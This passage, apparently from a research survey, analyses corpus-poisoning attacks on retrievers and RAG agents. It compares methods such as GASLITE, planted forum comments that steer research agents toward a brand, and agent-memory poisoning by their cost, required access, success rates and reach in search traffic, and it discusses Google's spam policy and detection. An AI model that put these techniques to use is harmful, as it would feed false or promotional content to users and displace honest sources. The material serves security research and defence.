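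Two of the three open-source agents do use embeddings after the search. Co-STORM uses them to decide which unused texts to bring back into the discussion. OmniThink cuts pages into chunks of about 1,000 characters and passes on the three chunks most similar to each section of its report, much like the chunk retrieval in the full-pipeline tests. With snippets and one target page, 60% of the OmniThink sessions that retrieved the page cited it, compared with 100% for Co-STORM, which has no such step. Zhang and colleagues attribute OmniThink's greater resistance to the similarity test.

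With full threads, though, OmniThink cited the target in 76% of the sessions that retrieved it and named the brand in only 30%, so much of the loss occurred later, when the language model wrote the report. The attacker had not optimised the text for the embedding model, but a passage about the right subject was often similar enough, as PoisonedRAG's bare payloads had been on HotpotQA.

### Google's spam policy

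On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Search Engine Journal reports that a spam update that began in June enforces these policies. They would cover a comment planted to steer Google's AI answers. The Fudan tests ran in March and April, before the clarification, so they do not measure its effect.

Detection is difficult because the planted text reads like ordinary advice and sits on a page that deserves its rank. Demoting the thread, the usual penalty for spam, would also penalize everyone else who wrote in it. Search Engine Journal adds that the line between earning a mention and engineering one is unclear, and that Google has not said whether it will use a dedicated update or rely on its existing automated system and manual reviews. A business displaced from an AI answer by an invented rival usually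 has no way to find out.

The policy also applies only to Google Search. Another company's research agent may read the same thread, and whether it repeats the comment depends on that company's filters. The service is already for sale. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to publicise an invented research topic, and the vendor put 13 posts on five public platforms within 28 minutes. ByteDance's search tool, Doubao, cited one of them within the hour and repeated its planted details. A single purchase is not enough to estimate a success rate for such vendors.

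## What each choice of target costs

An attacker has to write or compute the passages, get them into the corpus, and obtain whatever else the method requires, such as the retriever's weights or a sample of queries. The table compares these requirements for the main attacks. All figures for Ben-Tov and Sharif are for E5, a popular open retriever, on MS MARCO. The last column uses each study's own measure of success, so its percentages can't be used to rank the attacks.

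| Attacker | Targeted queries | Passages (share of corpus) | Computation or money | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, black-box | One known question | 5 (0.0002%) | One to three drafts by GPT-4 | None | False answer to 88–97% of questions |
| Chang and colleagues | One known question | 1 (0.00001%) | $0.21–0.76 | The embedding model's API | Top 5 for typically over 80% of queries on MS MARCO |
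| Ben-Tov and Sharif | One known question | 1 (0.00001%) | 55 minutes | Weights | First for every query |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Queries with a trigger word | 1 (0.00001%) | One optimised prefix per word | Weights of retriever and language model | Top 5 for 38–100%, depending on retriever and word |
| Chen and colleagues, driving agent | Requests with the attacker's phrase | 20 (0.09%) | One optimised phrase | Weights, the agent's memory, the user's request | Only the attacker's entries retrieved in 78–84% of cases |
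| Gong and colleagues | Questions on a controversial subject | 5 edited documents | Edits by a language model, ten optimised tokens | A public ranking model | Chosen side's share of the top 3 up by 22–45 points |
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Queries about one concept | 10 (0.00011%) | 9 hours | Weights, a sample of queries | Top 10 for 70% of held-out queries |
| Zhong and colleagues | Queries of every kind | 50 (0.002%) | 5,000 steps per passage | Weights, 132,803 queries | Top 20 for 19–99%, depending on retriever |
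| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Queries of every kind | 100 (0.0011%) | Nearly 4 days | Weights, 25,000 queries | Top 10 for 9.5% of held-out queries |
| Continuous-space attack | Whatever retrieves one document | 1 per document | 2 minutes | Weights, the document | Top 10 for 32–50% of queries that lead to the document |
| Li and colleagues | Whatever retrieves one document | None, edits the document | 23 seconds | The right to edit it | 1–15% fewer relevant documents in the top 50 |
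| Zhang and colleagues | Questions on one topic | 1 comment, no new page | One short text | A search engine, an account | Brand named in 22–37% of sessions |

Every attack with a time given in its row takes little computation, with the longest job running for less than four days on one graphics card. The access an attacker needs varies much more. Zou and colleagues' attacker only needs to be able to add text, while Chen and colleagues' attacker has to get a phrase into other people's requests.

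Budgets set per question add up, because all the passages go into one shared corpus. *Divide and Doubt* uses five passages for each of 100 questions, or 500 in total, five times as many as in the universal attack on E5.

Attackers may not need to know the whole query. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) inserted five passages per query into SciFact, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, and varied how many of the query's words the passages contained. For 162 long queries, using two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of each query's content words, put an inserted passage in the top ten 39.5% of the time. Using four words did so 89.5% of the time. The search system combined BM25 with an older vector method based on which words occur together. They tested a modern dense retriever only with passages containing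 the complete query, and an inserted passage reached the top ten every time.

Model weights are often free. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted seven open models among the ten best retrievers on a public leaderboard. For closed models, an API may be enough, as Chang and colleagues found for single queries. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) also reports a successful attack on OpenAI's embedding model, using a black-box method that other researchers had developed to break chatbots' safety training. TROPT is a free toolkit of more than 40 ready-made procedures for optimising text. It reduces the programming work, which tables like the one above leave out.

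### Four targets on one retriever

Keeping the retriever and corpus the same makes the effect of the target easier to see. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their optimiser, GASLITE, on an Nvidia 3090, a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and allowed at most 4,000 seconds per passage. On E5, GASLITE used 83% of that time, or about 55 minutes per passage. I calculated the times below by multiplying 55 minutes by the number of passages.

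| Target on E5 and MS MARCO | Passages | Poisoning rate | Time on one card | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 0.000011% | 55 minutes | Ranked first |
| 123 recorded Harry Potter queries, one by one | 123 | 0.0014% | 4.7 days | Ranked first for each, if the single-query result holds |
| All queries about one concept | 10 | 0.00011% | 9.2 hours | Top 10 for 70% of held-out queries |
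| Queries of every kind | 100 | 0.0011% | 3.8 days | Top 10 for 9.5% of held-out queries |

MS MARCO contains 123 queries about Harry Potter. An attacker who had all of them could build a passage for each, but a search engine might not retrieve those passages for new wordings. Some new questions would resemble an old one closely enough to retrieve its passage, but the single-query experiment doesn't measure how many.

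The concept attack takes a twelfth as many passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects that recur in MS MARCO's queries, including Harry Potter, vaccines and mortgages. For each subject, they built ten passages from half of the queries and tested them on the other half. The 70% is the average over the eight subjects. Harry Potter was easier to attack than most, at 81%, or about 50 of 62 held-out queries.

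The success of a universal attack depends heavily on how many results the system uses. At least one of the same 100 passages reached the top 100 for 56% of queries. A system that sends 100 candidates to a reranker would therefore include an adversarial passage for more than half of its queries, though the reranker might rank it too low to matter.

The paper rounds its poisoning rates down. It gives "≤0.0001%" for ten passages, although its table on product promotion lists the more exact 0.00011%. Similarly, 100 passages are slightly more than 0.001% of the corpus. The differences are too small to affect the conclusions.

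The running times could be much shorter. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that many results, including those for single queries, would need less computation if the optimiser stopped early. An attacker can also build the passages on several GPUs at once, since each passage is a separate job.

A larger sample of queries adds little to GASLITE's running time, because it averages the query vectors once and then works with the average. In a test with one Harry Potter passage on E5, it reached 85% of the sample queries. A version that compared the passage with each query separately, as the 2023 method does, reached 7%. That version also lacked another improvement, and the code favoured the averaged form, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

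Extra computation does not make up for a weak method. With ten passages per concept, the 2023 method took slightly more time than GASLITE but reached an average of 16% of held-out queries across the nine retrievers, while GASLITE reached just over 60%. Query stuffing took almost no time and reached 1%.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried an attack that doesn't need the model's weights. The attacker looks up the top result for each sample query and has a language model summarise them into a suffix. On E5, ten passages with such suffixes reached 18% of held-out queries about Harry Potter and 2% of those about mortgages, while GASLITE reached 81% of the Harry Potter queries and 72% of the mortgage queries.

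At Chang and colleagues' price of $0.21 per query, optimising 123 passages through an API would cost roughly $26. With the most expensive model they tested, at $0.76 per query, it would cost about $93. These prices apply to embedding models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba, not to E5, which anyone can download and run without an API bill. Paying for all 123 would not guarantee success, since some of Chang and colleagues' attacks on MS MARCO failed.

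An attacker can avoid some of this work by reusing a prefix. When Chang and colleagues put a prefix optimised for one payload in front of other payloads, it still raised their similarity to the query, in some cases from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76. They measured similarity, not rank, so a reused prefix might still fall short of the top results.

Posting may cost more than computing. The Fudan team paid a vendor $14 for 13 posts. At that price, 123 posts would cost about $132 and ten about $11. However, those posts were readable articles, and moderators might remove passages that end in gibberish.

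### Why the next passage wins less

Let C(a) be the set of queries for which passage a enters the top k. Adding a to a set A of passages gains only the queries that the others have not already won:

$$\text{gain}(a\mid A)=\Big|\,C(a)\setminus\bigcup_{b\in A}C(b)\,\Big|$$

This number cannot rise as A grows. On E5, one passage reached 43% of held-out queries about a concept and ten reached 70%, so the other nine added an average of about three percentage points each.

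The universal attack behaves differently at first. One passage reached almost no queries on E5, while 100 reached 9.5%. This does not contradict the formula, because an attacker with a larger budget divides the sample into smaller groups, which are easier to suit, and builds every passage again instead of adding to the first. Even with 100 passages, each has to suit an average of 250 sample queries, compared with about six in the Harry Potter attack.

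If the attacker targets only one query, extra passages can serve to displace genuine documents. When Sung and colleagues inserted one passage containing the query and a payload into SciFact, it reached the top ten of their combined search system every time. More copies could not improve on this, but they lowered the share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten. That share was 66% without an attack, 65% with one inserted passage, 59% with three and 55% with five.

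Choosing the best set of passages is a version of set cover, the problem of deciding whether some B sets from a given list together contain every element. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

A reduction shows that the attacker's problem is at least as hard. It turns any set-cover problem with n elements into an attack:

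1. Make each element a query. Query i has a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else.
2. Make each set s a candidate passage. Its vector has 1/√|s| in the positions of the set's elements and 0 elsewhere, so its length is 1.
3. Assume that the k-th best genuine passage scores just under 1/√n on every query.

A candidate scores 1/√|s|, which is at least 1/√n, on the queries in its set s and 0 on all others, so it enters the top k for exactly the queries in its set. The attacker can enter the top k for all n queries with B candidates only if B of the original sets cover every element. A fast way to choose the best passages would also solve set cover quickly.

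This version assumes the attacker chooses from a fixed list of candidates. In the proof in Ben-Tov and Sharif's appendix, the attacker can use any vector of length 1 and must score 1 on a query to win it. A vector of length 1 can reach that score only on a query whose vector is identical to it, whatever the original sets contained, so the printed proof does not work.

Worst-case hardness doesn't protect a search engine, because the attacker only needs a good set of passages. If the candidate passages come from a fixed list, a greedy method that always adds the passage winning the most additional queries will win at least 63% as many queries as the best possible set. But the attacker must know which queries each candidate would win, which depends on the corpus. Chang and colleagues state that finding a successful prefix for even one query is NP-hard when the attacker cannot see the corpus,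 yet their random search usually finds one.

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared several ways of dividing the sample and settled on k-means, a standard clustering method. For query vectors of length 1, it tries to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{q\in Q_i}\lVert q-\bar q_i\rVert^2\;=\;|Q|-\sum_{i=1}^{B}|Q_i|\,\lVert\bar q_i\rVert^2$$

where Q_i is the i-th group of queries and q̄_i is its average vector. Since the length of q̄_i limits how closely one passage can match the group, k-means favours groups that a single passage can match well. But it ignores whether the match is close enough to outrank genuine passages, which is what decides whether the attacker wins a query.

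Greedy selection can take this into account. On MiniLM, a greedy method beat k-means by about half a percentage point at budgets below 100 passages. But it requires the score of each query's tenth-ranked passage, which an attacker without access to the corpus does not have. K-means does not need that score and did better overall.

### How far a perfect attack would get

At 55 minutes per passage, building 1,000 passages would take 38 days on one GPU. To study budgets that large, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated the attack with ideal vectors at the group averages, as in their universal test, and called it "perfect". For retrievers that use the dot product, they scaled each vector to the length that only 1% of genuine passage vectors exceed.

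With ten passages per concept, GASLITE achieved most of the simulated attack's success on all nine retrievers, so better optimisation would improve a concept attack relatively little unless the attacker also found better positions. The universal attack on E5 has much more room for improvement, since GASLITE's 100 passages reached only about a fifth as many queries as the ideal vectors.

Ben-Tov and Sharif extended the universal simulation to 1,000 passages, a poisoning rate of about 0.01%. They report that success could rise above its level at 100 passages, with large differences between retrievers. This suggests that useful positions remain after the first hundred, though it does not show that an attacker could write text to reach them. The gap on E5 at 100 passages gives reason to expect lower success from real text.

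On dot-product retrievers, however, a real attacker could do better than the simulation by producing longer vectors than it allows.

### From queries won to searches reached

Dividing the number of test queries won by the number of passages is a misleading way to compare attacks, because the result depends on the size of the test set. On E5, the ten Harry Potter passages won about 50 of 62 held-out queries, or five each, while the ten mortgage passages won about 127 of 177, or nearly 13 each. The mortgage attack won a smaller share of its target queries, but looks more than twice as productive only because MS MARCO contains more mortgage queries.

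The same problem affects the comparison with the universal attack. Its 100 passages won about 660 of roughly 7,000 queries, or 6.6 per passage, more than the Harry Potter passages averaged. With half as many test queries, the same passages would have averaged 3.3, even with the same chance of success on each query.

Multiplying the share reached by query traffic, meaning the number of searches that people make, avoids this problem:

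$$\text{searches reached}=T\cdot\Pr_{q\sim D}\big[\,A\cap\mathrm{Top}_k(q\mid P\cup A)\neq\emptyset\,\big]$$

T is the number of searches in the targeted group over some period, such as a day. The distribution D must reflect how often people make each search, so a question that 1,000 people ask counts 1,000 times.

Suppose a search engine receives a million searches a day, including 500 about Harry Potter and 2,000 identically worded searches for who runs a certain company. These traffic figures are invented, and the example assumes the success rates on E5 hold for this traffic. One passage aimed at the company question would reach 2,000 searches a day. Ten passages aimed at Harry Potter searches would reach 405, and 100 universal passages would reach 95,000.

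The universal attack reaches by far the most searches, but few of them are relevant to any particular message. If it succeeds equally often on every subject, it reaches about 48 of the Harry Potter searches. The ten concept passages would reach over eight times as many, so they better suit someone who wants to spread a claim about Harry Potter. A spammer who doesn't care who sees the message would prefer the universal attack.

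For an attacker who values every search equally, which target is better depends on the concept's share of traffic. One hundred universal passages reach 9.5% of all searches, while ten concept passages reach 70% of searches about their concept. The ten reach as many searches as the hundred only if the concept accounts for about 13.5% of traffic. Per passage, the two kinds reach equally many searches when that share is about 1.4%. Few single subjects are likely to account for that much of a general search engine's traffic, but one product easily could in a company's help centre.

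Published success rates usually give each test query equal weight, so they may differ from the share of real searches that an attack would affect. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the held-out queries closest to the attacker's sample were mostly popular ones, such as the price of an iPhone. When they kept only the 30% of held-out queries least similar to the sample, success fell from 64% to 57% for iPhone queries and from 72% to 59% for mortgage queries. If popular queries are easier to attack, weighting each query by how often people search for it would raise the estimated share.

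This measure counts appearances in the results, not changed answers or people persuaded, so it overstates the effect on a RAG system.

### What the poisoning rate leaves out

As the single-query attacks showed, an inserted passage competes only with the genuine passages that best answer the query. Adding a million passages about other subjects would therefore lower the poisoning rate without making the attack any harder, while ten excellent answers to the targeted question could defeat it and barely change the rate.

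In Zhong and colleagues' transfer test, the same 50 passages succeeded more often in HotpotQA than in ArguAna, even though their share of the collection was about 600 times smaller in HotpotQA. But the two collections also have very different queries.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's test with an invented phone brand shows the same thing within one corpus. They added 200 passages promoting real phones to MS MARCO, then inserted ten optimised passages for the fictional brand. These put the brand in E5's top ten for 76.2% of held-out questions about buying a phone. Before the attack, the iPhone, mentioned in about 115,000 passages, appeared for 77.5%. Ten unoptimised copies of the fictional brand's advertisement never reached the top ten.

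Corpus size can still affect success indirectly, because a larger collection is more likely to contain good answers. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a lower success rate, with 79.3% of attempts reaching the top ten, when about 3,450 passages were inserted into a corpus of 5 million (0.069%). Stronger competition from genuine passages could explain the drop, but confirming this would require measuring their similarity scores.

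There is also no standard way to calculate the poisoning rate. Sung and colleagues attacked every SciFact query with five passages each, inserting 1,500 in total, and reported a rate of 22.45%. They divided by the size of the corpus after the insertion. Dividing by the original 5,183 documents gives 28.9%. The difference is negligible for ten passages among millions but not for an attack on this scale.

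Errors in corpus size also distort the insertion rate. Chang and colleagues list NFCorpus at about 36,000 documents, whereas Sung and colleagues count 3,633. One inserted passage would be 0.003% of the corpus by the first count and 0.03% by the second, although users would see the same results.

Sung and colleagues recommend reporting the corpus share alongside the number of passages per target and the number of targets. In their attack on single queries, five passages made up only 0.10% of SciFact, but all five targeted the same query, which is a very different threat from randomly corrupting 0.10% of documents. They also recommend counting how often any adversarial passage appears, including those aimed at other queries. When they attacked every NFCorpus query at once using the older vector method, a passage built for the query reached the top ten 80.5% of the time, but some adversarial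 passage did so 96.6% of the time. On average, the attacker's passages filled seven of the ten places.

The poisoning rate still helps estimate how hard it is to find the adversarial passages. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of genuine passages. In MS MARCO, it would flag about 88,000 of them to catch at most ten adversarial ones. In FiQA, which has 57,638 texts, it would flag about 580. A defender may be able to review 580 passages by hand, but probably not 88,000.

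To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten adversarial passages through random checks, a defender has to inspect about 26% of the collection, which is 2.3 million passages in MS MARCO and about 15,000 in FiQA. The low rate of adversarial passages in MS MARCO makes random inspection an impractical way to find the attack, but it gives little indication of whether the attack will succeed.
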